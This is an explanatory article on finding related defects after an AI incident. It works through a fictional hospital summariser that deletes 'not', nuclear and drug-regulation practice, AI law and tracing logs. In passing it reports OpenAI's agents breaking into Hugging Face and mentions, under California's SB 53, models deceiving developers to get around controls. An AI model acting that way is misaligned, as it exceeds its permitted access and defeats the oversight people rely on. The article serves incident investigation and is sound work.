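# Searching for related defects after an AI incident: scoping, tracing and rechecking accepted outputs

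## What a related defect is and why AI systems produce them in groups

A related defect is a fault that shares a cause with one already found, or a further result of that same fault. The term matters in AI because the first failure found is often not the only one. When a user complains about a wrong answer or a reviewer catches a bad decision, the people who run the system repair what that person showed them. But the same model has also been producing answers and decisions for everyone else. Finding the other failures is a separate job from repairing the first, and most of the vocabulary for that search comes from quality management and nuclear plant inspection.

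### A hospital summariser

In a fictional hospital, a language model summarises patients' notes and doctors sign off the summaries. On 1 March the hospital installs version 4.2 of the summariser. To reduce computation, the new version deletes common short words from long notes before the model reads them, and "not" is on the list of words to delete. A medication note that says "patient should not take ibuprofen" can become "patient should take ibuprofen". Only some summaries are wrong, because short notes are left intact and the model correctly guesses the missing word in some long ones from the rest of the page.

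In April a pharmacist compares a summary with the note it summarizes, notices that a word is missing and stops the prescription. On 20 April the hospital switches off version 4.2 of the model that wrote the summary. By then the model has written 20,000 summaries that doctors accepted, and nobody knows how many of them are wrong. Staff have copied 3,000 of them into referral letters, and the hospital's software team has used 400 to train a smaller, cheaper model for the same work. Two other hospitals also run version 4.2.

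### The terms

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm or a wrong result that mattered. The prescription that the pharmacist stopped is one example. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains how editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public catalogue of harms in which AI played a part, classify near misses. They count an event as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. The stopped prescription qualifies because the pharmacist was outside the system. If a built-in filter had blocked the summary, the event usually would not qualify, but the blocked summary would be just as useful to someone searching for related defects.

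A defect is a fault in a model, tool, dataset, prompt or test set-up that can produce incidents. In the hospital it is the step that deletes "not". Unlike an incident, which happens at a particular time, a defect persists until somebody removes it, and it may produce many incidents or none. Quality managers have used the word more narrowly. ERA's *Defect*, a glossary page of the EU Agency for Railways, reproduces the definition from the 2015 vocabulary of the standards body ISO as a "nonconformity related to an intended or specified use", with a note that the word has legal connotations in product liability. ISO's *Quality management* (2026) replaced the 2015 edition in May 2026 and modified some definitions, so that definition may be out of date.

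The glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a correction as action to eliminate a detected nonconformity, as when the hospital rewrites the patient's summary. A corrective action, which the IAEA ties to preventing recurrence, eliminates the cause, as when the vendor takes "not" off the list. Neither includes checking the other summaries already on file, so even if both are done perfectly, the hospital could still have 19,999 that no one has looked at again.

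The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Supplemental Inspection Program* (2022) defines two terms that inspectors of American nuclear plants use to decide how far to look. Extent of condition is how far the actual condition exists elsewhere in a plant, whether in equipment, procedures or the way people work. Extent of cause is the potential for the root cause to exist elsewhere. The second term therefore covers faults that the same cause may have produced in another form.

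An example in NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026) illustrates the difference. A plant had found the root causes of a misalignment in its safety injection system, which pumps emergency cooling water into the reactor. The fire protection staff saw that their fire suppression systems relied on the same tagging and alignment method, so the same root causes could affect those systems too. Their feedback led to a change in the fire systems' control procedure and formal training for all fire protection personnel. Searching for the same condition would have meant looking for other misaligned systems, but the fire staff asked where else the method was used.

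In the hospital example, the extent of condition includes the two other hospitals, whose copies of version 4.2 contain the same deletion step. To illustrate the extent of cause, suppose the fault arose because the vendor used a general-purpose word list without testing it on clinical text. If the vendor's allergy-alert tool uses the same list, it may turn "no known allergies" into "known allergies", which is a different fault in a different product. Extent of condition is easier to determine for software than for valves, because identical copies contain identical faults and nobody has to inspect each one, but extent of cause is no easier, because it depends on what people did and whether they did it elsewhere.

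An accepted output is a result that passed its check and that people relied on before anyone knew of the defect, such as a summary that a doctor signed on 10 March. The exposure window runs from the last time the system was known to be sound until the defect was contained. For the hospital, that is 1 March to 20 April, or 51 days counting both ends. If the hospital began its search at the date of the first reported summary, it would miss the summaries written in the weeks before. NRC inspectors similarly check when a problem occurred, when the plant identified it, how long it existed, and whether anyone had an earlier chance to catch it.

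The hospital is lucky to have a clear start date. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a real case without one, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of tax fraud against families, and it remains unclear exactly when the problematic components entered the decision process. When the start date is unknown, the cautious choice is to extend the search window back to the last date for which there is positive evidence that the system worked.

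### Why the failures come in groups

The most obvious reason is scale. Paeth and colleagues observe that a fixed AI system can repeatedly harm different people in nearly the same way. Their examples include machine translation that repeats the same gender bias for many users, and chatbots with millions of monthly users, where even a small probability of a made-up answer can mean that thousands of people receive one. The expected number of failures is the number of outputs times the failure rate. If version 4.2 spoiled only one summary in a thousand, the hospital would have 20 bad ones on file. The observation by Paeth and colleagues is a qualitative lesson from editing more than 750 incidents, not a measurement of how often incidents share a cause.

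A hospital with enough tired clerks would also have many errors, but the clerks would make different mistakes, whereas the summariser makes the same mistake on the same kind of note. Because a language model's wording can vary from run to run, the failure may be a strong tendency rather than a certainty, but it is still tied to a pattern in the input. The pattern is bad for patients, but it helps reviewers find related defects. If the summariser deletes a "not" from a long medication note, reviewers have a reason to pull every long medication note that contains a negation, while a random slip would give them no hint of where to look next.

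Failures of one system need not share a cause. Paeth and colleagues point to accidents involving the same models of automated car, where one incident came from unexpected braking on a highway and another from a misread stop sign. Accident reports often lack the technical detail needed to tell such cases apart, so investigators group them together. Someone who fixes the braking problem and closes the whole group leaves the stop sign problem unfixed.

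The size of the group depends partly on where the fault lies. *A Defect Classification Framework for AI-Based Software Systems (AI-ODC)* (Alannsary, 2025) sorts defects into those in the data, those in training and those in inference (the stage at which a finished model produces its answers), with a further class for ordinary software faults unrelated to AI. The scheme raises the severity of systemic failures, such as poisoned training data, and allows a lower rating for a single faulty inference. This makes sense for a search, because a fault in the training data can affect every answer the model gives on the subject. But the paper's case study, which classified bugs from a public machine-learning dataset, does not test this rule by measuring how far each kind of fault spreads. The number of outputs that pass through the faulty part is a better guide to the size of the group than the class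 of defect. The hospital's deletion step, for example, would probably count as ordinary software, yet it affects every long note.

Defects can also spread when people copy outputs or use them to train other models. When a doctor pastes a summary into a referral letter, the letter is filed at another practice, and correcting the original summary does not correct it. The smaller model was trained on 400 pairs of notes and summaries, and some of those summaries may have recommended drugs that the notes prohibited. If the model learned to drop negations from these examples, its defect does not depend on a deletion step, and the vendor's repair of version 4.2 will not fix it. The hospital would have to test whether a handful of bad examples among 400 was enough to cause this.

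### Incidents and their variants

People who catalogue AI failures have to decide whether to count related failures separately. The AI Incident Database (AIID) went public in November 2020, and two years later its editors had worked through more than 2,000 reports. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) illustrates the problem with a facial recognition system that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. If every misidentification came to light and counted as a new incident, editors who write up and classify incidents by hand would soon be overwhelmed.

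Their solution was the variant, an incident that has the same causes as a known one, does similar harm and involves the same AI system. Editors file it under the known incident, and McGregor and colleagues proposed an identifier that adds a variant number after the incident number. In a post announcing the change, they said that variants were also meant to help assemble large sets of inputs that had led to harm, which could then be used in safety testing. A variant needs no report outside the database, according to a note on AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026), the record of the July 2026 break-in at the model-hosting company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

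The current guide keeps the three tests but loosens one, requiring only that the causes be substantially similar. Atherton and McGregor advise using a weaker link, the "related incident", when the system in either event is unknown or the mechanisms differ substantially. They also let editors open a separate incident when merging would hide distinct actors, locations or institutional responses.

Under these rules, a second patient harmed by a missing "not" would be a variant of the first incident. A patient harmed the same way at one of the other two hospitals would also be a variant, unless the editors preferred a separate record for each institution. Harm from the smaller model or the allergy-alert tool would be a related incident at most, because each is a different system. A wrong summary that nobody relied on would usually not be an incident. Atherton and McGregor treat an incorrect answer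 without a harmful consequence as either an "issue", the database's word for a harm that has yet to occur or be detected, or an ordinary product error.

These boundaries are sensible for a catalogue of harms but too narrow for a hospital looking for related defects, which most needs to find the incorrect summaries that have not yet harmed anyone.

### Back, sideways and forward

A search for related defects runs in three directions. It goes back to outputs that people have already accepted, sideways to other systems with the same cause, and forward to whatever people built from the outputs. Suppose the hospital had rewritten the one summary that the pharmacist caught and done nothing else. Version 4.2 would have gone on running there after 20 April, and the rest would look like this:

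| Direction | What the hospital would look for | What the single repair leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Back | Other wrong summaries from the exposure window | 19,999 accepted summaries that nobody has rechecked |
| Sideways | Other systems with the deletion step, or with the same word list behind them | Version 4.2 at two other hospitals, still writing summaries, and possibly the allergy-alert tool |
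| Forward | Documents and models made from the summaries | Up to 3,000 referral letters, and a smaller model trained on 400 summaries |

The figures overlap, because the letters and the training examples both came from the same 20,000 summaries, and one summary may have been used in both. They are also a minimum. Each of the other two hospitals has its own accepted summaries, and probably letters, so every find in the sideways direction starts a new search back and forward. That is an argument for warning the other hospitals before anyone starts on the 19,999 old summaries, because the other hospitals add to theirs every day, while the number of old summaries is fixed.

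Narrow repairs are common in nuclear plants, and the NRC's list of common problems in root cause analysis begins with "narrowly defining the scope." In one of its examples, a tagging error leaves a valve in the wrong position. The plant's staff search their records and find a similar earlier error, which they had addressed only by training individuals. The NRC expects them to document why that response was inadequate. The hospital's equivalent of that training would be reminding the doctor who signed the pharmacist's summary to read more carefully.

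## What quality standards and laws require after the first defect

Drug makers, nuclear plants and testing laboratories have worked for decades under rules that require more than fixing the first defect. Some of these rules require a search for the same fault elsewhere, and others require a recheck of results that people have already relied on. AI law, which is newer, requires companies to report serious incidents and repair the system, but the main European and Californian provisions do not expressly require them to recheck old outputs.

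### Drug batches

The most explicit duty is in American drug regulation. Under 21 CFR 211.192, *Production record review*, a quality control unit must review and approve the production records of every batch before release. The manufacturer must investigate if a batch or one of its components fails any specification, or if the records contain an unexplained discrepancy, such as a yield outside the set limits. This applies even if the batch has already left the factory. The investigation must extend to other batches of the same drug, and to other drugs that "may have been associated" with the failure, and the manufacturer must keep a written record of its conclusions and follow-up.

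The word "may" means that a manufacturer cannot wait for proof of a link before looking at a second product. A narrower provision on dietary supplements in the Code of Federal Regulations, *When must an investigation be conducted of your manufacturing processes*, requires the maker of a returned supplement to investigate other batches only if the reason for the return implicates them. Even the drug rule leaves the manufacturer to judge which products might be associated, and a manufacturer that doesn't understand the cause well will judge badly.

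If the drug rule applied to the hospital in the earlier example, the pharmacist's discovery in April would require the hospital to investigate the other summaries from version 4.2 and probably the vendor's allergy-alert tool. Deciding what counts as a batch would be awkward, because a drug batch has a number and a definite size, whereas a model produces outputs continuously. The nearest equivalent is all the output of one version, but a vendor may change a prompt or a filter without changing the version number.

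### Nuclear plants

The nuclear rules are less direct. *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants* in the Code of Federal Regulations, usually called Appendix B, applies to companies that seek a permit to build a reactor or a licence to run one. Criterion XVI requires them to promptly identify and correct conditions adverse to quality. If a condition is significant, they must also determine its cause and act to preclude repetition. NRC's *Corrective action*, the parallel rule for storing spent fuel, has nearly the same wording. Neither rule mentions extent of condition, but a plant can hardly preclude repetition if the same fault remains in another system.

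The explicit requirement to look elsewhere comes from the NRC's inspection procedures, which are instructions for inspectors, not plants. The agency grades findings by their importance to safety or security, from Green (very low) through White and Yellow to Red (high). One or two White findings can lead to a supplemental inspection, in which inspectors determine whether the plant has identified both the extent of condition and the extent of cause. The NRC does not expect inspectors to redo the plant's analysis, but they must do more than confirm that one exists. The agency estimates that the inspection takes 16 to 40 hours for one White finding and 80 to 120 for two. If both findings are in the same area of plant safety, inspectors also examine the plant's analysis of shared causes. If any of the inspection's objectives is not met, the inspection normally continues or leads to another.

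Inspectors also check whether the plant's response covers the full extent of the problem. The procedure warns that plants sometimes rely too heavily on new procedures or training alone, and tells inspectors to consider more comprehensive solutions in such cases, such as a design change. When a plant's performance is worse, inspectors make their own independent assessment of the extent of condition and the extent of cause under the NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 3 (Degraded Performance) Inputs* (2021).

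The depth of the outside check therefore depends on how serious the first findings were. This is a sensible way to ration inspectors, but a trivial failure and a dangerous one can have the same cause. A missing "not" in a note about vitamins would look minor, though the step that deleted it could also reverse a warning about penicillin. A guide from EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, says the need for an extent-of-condition review is sometimes obvious at the start, but sometimes emerges only during the causal analysis, and occasionally only after repairs have begun. The guide therefore recommends keeping the question open throughout and warns against a "checklist mentality".

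### Instruments and management systems

Laboratory standards address a different risk, that a faulty method or instrument has already produced results somebody used. ISO/IEC 17025 applies to testing and calibration laboratories that want accreditation. Its clause 7.10 covers work that departs from the laboratory's own procedures or its agreement with the customer, for example because equipment was outside its limits. The laboratory must evaluate how significant the problem is, including its impact on previous results, and decide whether the work is still acceptable. Where necessary, it must notify customers and recall the work.

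Clause 7.6 of ISO 13485, the quality standard for medical device makers, imposes a similar duty. When a manufacturer finds that measuring equipment does not conform to requirements, it must assess and record the validity of the earlier measurements, then take appropriate action on the equipment and any affected product. A faulty gauge may have passed a few bad devices along with hundreds of good ones, and the manufacturer can't identify the bad ones from the gauge's own records.

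These two clauses fit AI unusually well, because companies often use a model as a measuring instrument, for example to grade other models' answers, screen job applications or flag suspicious scans. Repairing a faulty model doesn't correct the results it has already produced. Neither clause specifies how many old results to recheck, which depends on the risk and the evidence, and neither applies to an AI company merely because its product works like a measuring instrument.

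ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, and ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for managing AI, share a corrective-action clause, 10.2. When a nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement) occurs, the organisation must react to it, deal with the consequences and evaluate whether it needs to eliminate the cause. That evaluation includes determining whether similar nonconformities exist or could occur. This is the closest thing to a general duty to search for related defects.

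The clause is weaker than the drug rule. Companies adopt the standard voluntarily, unless a customer or contract requires it. The clause sets no minimum scope, so a company can examine one neighbouring product and record that it found nothing. It also depends on the requirements the organisation set for itself. If the hospital never required summaries to preserve negations, its staff might argue about whether a missing "not" is a nonconformity. Still, the duty to deal with the consequences could reasonably include the 3,000 referral letters, even though the clause doesn't mention old outputs.

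### The EU AI Act

Most of the relevant duties in the European Union's AI Act fall on providers, the companies that develop a system or market it under their name, and apply only to "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. That minimum would cover the hospital's 51-day exposure window if staff noticed the problem soon afterwards, but it would be little help with a fault that had run for three years.

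Article 20 contains the main duty to repair. A provider with reason to think that its system does not comply must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must inform the distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using it. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes and notify the authorities. As with vehicles, a recall or correction applies to every copy on the market, so it would cover the two other hospitals running version 4.2. It would not necessarily cover the allergy-alert tool, which is a separate product, and Article 20 does not require anyone to reread the summaries on file.

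Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides* describes how AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, translates this into indicators of how the system is running, automatic alerts when those indicators vary, and periodic tests of performance and accuracy. This monitoring might well find related failures, but its purpose is to establish whether the system still complies. A provider could do that by testing the current version, without rechecking past outputs.

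Article 73 covers serious incidents, such as those that lead to death, serious harm to health or a breach of fundamental rights. According to the law firm Jones Walker, providers have two to fifteen days to report an incident, depending on its severity and type. They must then investigate the incident and the system concerned, assess the risk and take corrective action. They must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This requirement preserves evidence that a wider search would need, but the investigation is tied to the reported incident.

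In September 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on how to apply Article 73 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft concentrates on one system failing once. They give the example of pricing algorithms in the German fuel market, which reacted to each other and raised prices without explicit coordination. They are concerned with interactions between systems rather than repeated failures of one system, but the drafting problem is similar. A form with space for only one event and one faulty system gives the person filling it in little reason to mention other cases.

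Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed Articles 12, 19 and 20. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The 2028 date would apply to the hospital's summariser if it counted as a medical device and needed outside assessment. Systems already on the market by the date that applies to them are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

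Articles 72 and 73 are in another chapter, which the new timetable does not postpone. But they concern high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk start only in December 2027 and August 2028. On a natural reading, the monitoring and reporting duties would apply to few systems before then.

The Omnibus also contains a repair duty that applies earlier. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban extends to systems not meant for this purpose if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no adequate safeguards. According to the European Union's explanation of the ban, the safeguards should also correct misuse that people observe or report, including ways around the protections. Because the test is whether the outcome is reproducible, blocking only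 the prompt in a complaint would probably not be enough. The provider would have to repair the class of failure but would not have to search for images the system had already made.

### General-purpose models and California

Article 55 of the AI Act separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. This duty does not depend on the high-risk dates. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI disclosed the event publicly and to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about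 safety incidents.

Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to report an incident's dates, harm and chain of events, with an analysis of the root cause. They also agree to report any patterns from their monitoring that they can reasonably connect to the incident, including data on near misses. This is the closest that European AI rules come to requiring information about related cases. It covers only patterns that a company has already detected, so a company that never searched its logs would have little to report.

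California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, binds developers of frontier models, which it defines by the amount of computation used in training. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The largest developers must also publish a framework describing how they identify and respond to them. A developer could promise in its framework to look for similar cases, but SB 53 doesn't require that promise.

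| Rule | What starts the duty | Similar cases elsewhere | Results already accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug rule, 21 CFR 211.192 | Failed specification or unexplained discrepancy | Other batches and associated drugs | Yes, including distributed batches |
| Criterion XVI and NRC inspections | Condition adverse to quality; inspection findings of White or above | Extent of condition and extent of cause | Not expressly |
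| ISO/IEC 17025, clause 7.10 | Nonconforming laboratory work | Not in this clause | Yes, impact on previous results |
| ISO 13485, clause 7.6 | Nonconforming measuring equipment | Other products affected | Yes, earlier measurements |
| ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001, clause 10.2 | Any nonconformity | Yes, with no minimum scope | Only as part of dealing with consequences |
| EU AI Act, Articles 20, 72 and 73 | Noncompliance, risk or serious incident; monitoring is continuous | Other copies of the same system | No express duty |
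| EU code of practice | Serious incident | Connected patterns already detected | No express duty |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | No | No |

### Whether such duties deter companies from looking

A stricter rule might lead a company to look less for defects, because finding one could require a costly search and a written record, and perhaps draw a regulator's attention. The risk is greatest under rules such as Article 73 and SB 53, whose deadlines run from when the company learns of an incident. A developer that doesn't read its logs may never trigger those deadlines.

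The drug rule reduces this problem by requiring the first review. A manufacturer can't release a batch without reviewing its records, and some discrepancies, such as a yield outside the limits, are numerical. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also treats routine internal audits differently from investigations of failures. Its inspectors don't ordinarily ask to see the audit reports, so that companies can be frank in them. But this protection doesn't cover records of what a company does in response to an audit. In an FDA example, an audit finds a problem with a mixing step and the company changes the mixing time. The company must keep the revised production records and any investigation into how the problem affected related batches, and make both available to inspectors.

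To give nuclear plants more incentive to find their own problems, NRC staff proposed in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) that a White finding should no longer count against a plant in the agency's assessment if the plant identified the problem itself. The staff had reviewed 84 findings above Green from 2015 to 2024, and estimated that plants had identified about 20 percent of the White ones. The estimate is rough because old inspection reports often leave it unclear who should be credited with finding the problem. It also can't show whether the current policy discourages plants from looking for problems, because a plant that finds and repairs a fault early may never receive a White finding, and those cases are missing from the sample.

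In *Staff Requirements* (2026), the NRC's commissioners approved the change but still required follow-up inspection. One commissioner supported the credit because of the incentive it created, while another acknowledged potential drawbacks but thought the staff could handle them. Since July 2026, White findings that a plant identifies itself no longer lead to the supplemental inspection described above, and inspectors instead follow them up as part of an annual sample. The plant has more reason to find the first defect, but may face a lighter check on how widely it searched for the rest.

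These fields suggest that the deterrence problem is manageable if regulators require routine checks and reward companies for finding their own faults. They also have outside inspectors, which most AI regulation lacks. The NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at every power reactor site, so a plant that chooses not to look for faults may still get caught. If AI law copied only the duty to investigate, without the inspectors or the required routine checks, it could lead companies to avoid looking for faults, as the objection predicts.

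### Compliance with the drug rule

A written duty to investigate doesn't guarantee that companies do so, or that they find anything when they do. *Production Record Review*, an article on FDA warning letters, reports that the drug rule was the paragraph the letters cited most often in the early 2010s. It counts 27 companies with violations in fiscal year 2011, 20 of them in the United States. A typical complaint was that the firm had not thoroughly investigated a batch's failure to meet its specifications. The counts show that some experienced manufacturers stopped investigating too early despite a clear legal duty, but they can't give a compliance rate because they leave out companies that investigated properly and those whose violations inspectors missed.

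*When to Widen the Investigation*, a blog post on quality management, quotes a 2025 FDA warning letter to the drug maker Sanofi, which had departed from its validated process by using a single-use component it had not validated. The FDA objected that there was "no retrospective review of batch records" for unexpired batches to find other undocumented departures. The letter establishes that this search was missing, but it does not show how many other departures the search would have found.

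## How to trace everything a defective model or tool has touched

The FDA could fault Sanofi for not reviewing its old batch records because drug makers have to keep them. Many organisations that use AI keep nothing comparable, so they have to work out what the defective system produced and where it went before they can recheck old outputs. The right logs make this fairly mechanical work instead of mostly guesswork.

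### The search procedure

The search has five steps:

1. Fix the defect's signature, a test that picks out the items the defect could have affected.
2. Set the start and end of the exposure window.
3. List every model version, prompt, dataset and tool that shares the cause.
4. Starting from that list, follow each recorded "made from" or "used by" link, and do the same for every item found, until no new item appears.
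5. Rank the items by how much harm they could do and whether anyone can still undo it.

Step 4 is a graph search. It starts with T₀, the set of systems from step 3. Each round forms Tₙ₊₁ by adding to Tₙ everything that its items produced during the window and everything that people made from its items. The search ends when a round adds nothing new (Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ), which must happen because the records are finite. The final set contains everything the defect could have reached through recorded links, but omits anything that nobody recorded. Most of the set may be fine, because a faulty system can touch an item without damaging it.

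Defining the signature is the easiest step to get wrong, because people tend to base it on the first example. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a search for a mostly harmless defect. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar, and a safety researcher asked colleagues to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in a check of its verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. After use rose further with GPT-5.4, staff found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which made mentions about 78 times as frequent per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The cause was a reward signal used to train that personality. The signal favoured outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets staff audited.

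That was a good clue to the cause, but a search limited to the Nerdy personality would have missed a third of the mentions. Searching for only the two words would also have been too narrow. When staff searched a later model's training data, they also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

In the hospital example, the obvious signature is a summary that lacks a "not" from the original note. A better signature would cover any long note that contains a word on the vendor's list of deleted words, whether or not anyone has complained about it. The list may also include "no" and "off", in which case "keep off aspirin" could become "keep aspirin".

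### The hospital, step by step

The table below applies the first four steps to the hospital example and adds some invented figures to the earlier ones. It covers only the hospital's own copy of version 4.2. Each of the other systems in step 3 needs a separate search.

| Step | What the hospital finds | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Signature | A long note containing "not", "no" or "off" | 1 known bad summary |
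| 2. Window | 1 March to 20 April | 51 days |
| 3. Shared cause | Version 4.2 at three hospitals, and possibly the allergy-alert tool | 4 systems |
| 4. Links, first round | Summaries that doctors accepted | 20,000 |
| Second round | 3,000 referral letters and the smaller model | 3,001 |
| Third round | 200 medication lists that other practices updated from the letters, and 600 summaries that the smaller model wrote in a trial | 800 |
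| Fourth round | Letters that quote the smaller model's summaries | 50 |
| Fifth round | Nothing new | 0 |

The hospital can use the signature to shorten its list of 23,851 items that the defect may have touched. Suppose that 8,000 of the original notes were long enough to trigger the deletion step and 5,000 of those contained one of the three words. The other 15,000 summaries are clear of this defect. Of the 3,000 letters, 900 quote one of the 5,000 suspect summaries, and 60 of the medication lists depend on those letters. This leaves 6,611 items, including the smaller model and everything made from it, which stay on the list because the model may have learned to drop negations from notes of any length.

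With a full trace on file, the hospital only has to run the filter again if somebody discovers next week that "nor" is also on the vendor's list. Applying the signature first and tracing only the 5,000 suspect summaries would save effort at first, but the hospital would then have to trace the newly suspect summaries from the beginning.

The hospital should first stop the systems that are still producing errors by switching off the smaller model and warning the other two hospitals. It should then rank the outputs by whether checking them could still prevent serious and permanent harm. Staff can correct a wrong entry in a current medication list before the next dose, but if a patient finished a course of tablets in March, a doctor can only check on the patient. The hospital might therefore begin with the 60 medication lists and, say, 400 suspect summaries about drugs that patients are still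 taking. It could then check the 950 letters, which are already in other people's files, and the smaller model's 600 summaries. The remaining 4,600 summaries would come last, and the hospital may read only a sample of them.

### What the log must contain

None of these counts is possible unless the hospital recorded certain things before anyone knew about the defect:

| Record | What the hospital uses it for |
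|---|---|
| Model version, with date and time | Separating summaries by version 4.2 from earlier ones |
| Prompt | Finding other uses of the same instructions, if those turn out to be the cause |
| Input | Applying the signature to the original note |
| Output | Comparing the summary with the note |
| Reviewer | Asking who accepted the summary, and what they checked it against |
| Destination | Finding the letters, medication lists and training sets |

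The input needs more care than the table suggests, because the hospital's system deletes part of the patient's note before the model reads it. There are therefore two inputs, the note as the doctor wrote it and the shortened text that the model read. If the log stores only the shortened text, "not" is missing from both the stored input and the summary, and a reviewer who compares them will find no error. The original note is enough to find wrong summaries, but staff need both texts to see that the deletion step caused them.

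Every item also needs an identifier that stays with it when somebody reuses it. The software team probably knows it trained the smaller model on 400 summaries, but unless it kept their identifiers, it can't tell which 400, or how many came from suspect notes.

For code written by AI, version-control software can hold part of this record. A team can require its coding tool to put the model's name and version in the message attached to each change, and the software can then show which change last touched any line. If the model turns out to mishandle dates, the team can pull up every change that is marked with its name and deals with dates. But if another programmer later reformats a line, the software will show their change as the latest, and code copied from a chat window or another project may never have been marked.

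### Bills of materials and signed records

A log covers what one organisation did with a model. Finding other products affected by the same cause requires knowing what went into each one. Software companies use a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components, which can show which products contain a vulnerable library. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds models, datasets, configuration and documentation. If the hospital's vendor had listed the word list as a component of each product that uses it, the vendor could check in minutes whether the allergy-alert tool is one of them.

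Most public models don't come with enough information to make a good AI bill of materials. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran an open-source generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average bill scored 54.31 out of 100 for completeness. That score overstates how useful the bills are for tracing, because every bill received full marks for required fields such as a serial number and a format version. The part that covers datasets, limitations and evaluation averaged 19.51%. Only 38,542 of the bills (39%) named any dataset, so someone looking for models trained on a faulty dataset would learn nothing from the other 61%. A named dataset isn't conclusive either, because the generator collects what the publisher disclosed, and the score measures whether a field is present rather than accurate.

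Some newer tools create the record during training instead of reconstructing it from public descriptions. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, which produces a signed bill of materials listing the datasets, the training environment and their hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes. Another tool, AICert, binds the training settings, dataset hashes and model outputs to a proof from the hardware. A signed record is good evidence that a particular dataset went into a model, but it doesn't show whether the dataset was sound.

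A bill of materials records what a product was made from. Tracing a defect forward requires knowing what people have since made from the product. To find out, an investigator has to collect the bills of all the later products and check each one for the defective component. This works for one vendor's own products but much less well for a public model that thousands of strangers have downloaded, because every one of them would have to publish a bill.

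### Vendor changes and copied text

A model's name can stay the same while the system behind it changes. In August 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure worsened some Claude models' answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a different context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. On 29 August, a change in how the company distributed requests began to increase the number affected. In the worst hour, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests (InfoQ, 2025). Two more faults began on 25 and 26 August. One corrupted outputs from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and from Sonnet 4 until 2 September, and the other affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

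A customer rechecking the affected outputs would have needed a different exposure window for each model. Even with the right windows, a log containing only the model's name couldn't show which requests had gone to a faulty server. Only the vendor could know that, so it is worth storing the vendor's identifier for each request in case the vendor agrees to look it up. Customers can also send the same test questions every day and keep the answers, which may reveal when something changed, but this is a weak defence against a rare fault. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, at least one of 50 daily questions would go there on only about one day in three, and even then the answer might look normal.

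A more ordinary problem is that nothing records the link when doctors paste summaries into letters by hand. The hospital would then have to get its figure of 3,000 letters by comparing texts, for example by searching all its letters for long runs of words that also occur in a summary. That would find pasted passages but not letters in which the doctor rephrased the summary. It would also miss a decision that a doctor made after reading a summary, unless the doctor mentioned it in writing. To find these cases, the hospital would have to check which patients received treatment after a doctor opened a suspect summary.

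### Deleted source material

Tracing every copy of an output is of little use if nobody can check the first one against its source. In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, sometimes invented passages that nobody had spoken, and that hospitals were using it anyway. *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) cites the researcher Allison Koenecke, who judged nearly 40% of the inventions she found to be harmful or concerning. Nabla, which sells a medical note-taking tool based on Whisper, deleted the original recordings. Futurism's *Emergency Room* reported that the tool had transcribed an estimated seven million medical visits, and that the company gave "data safety reasons" for the deletion.

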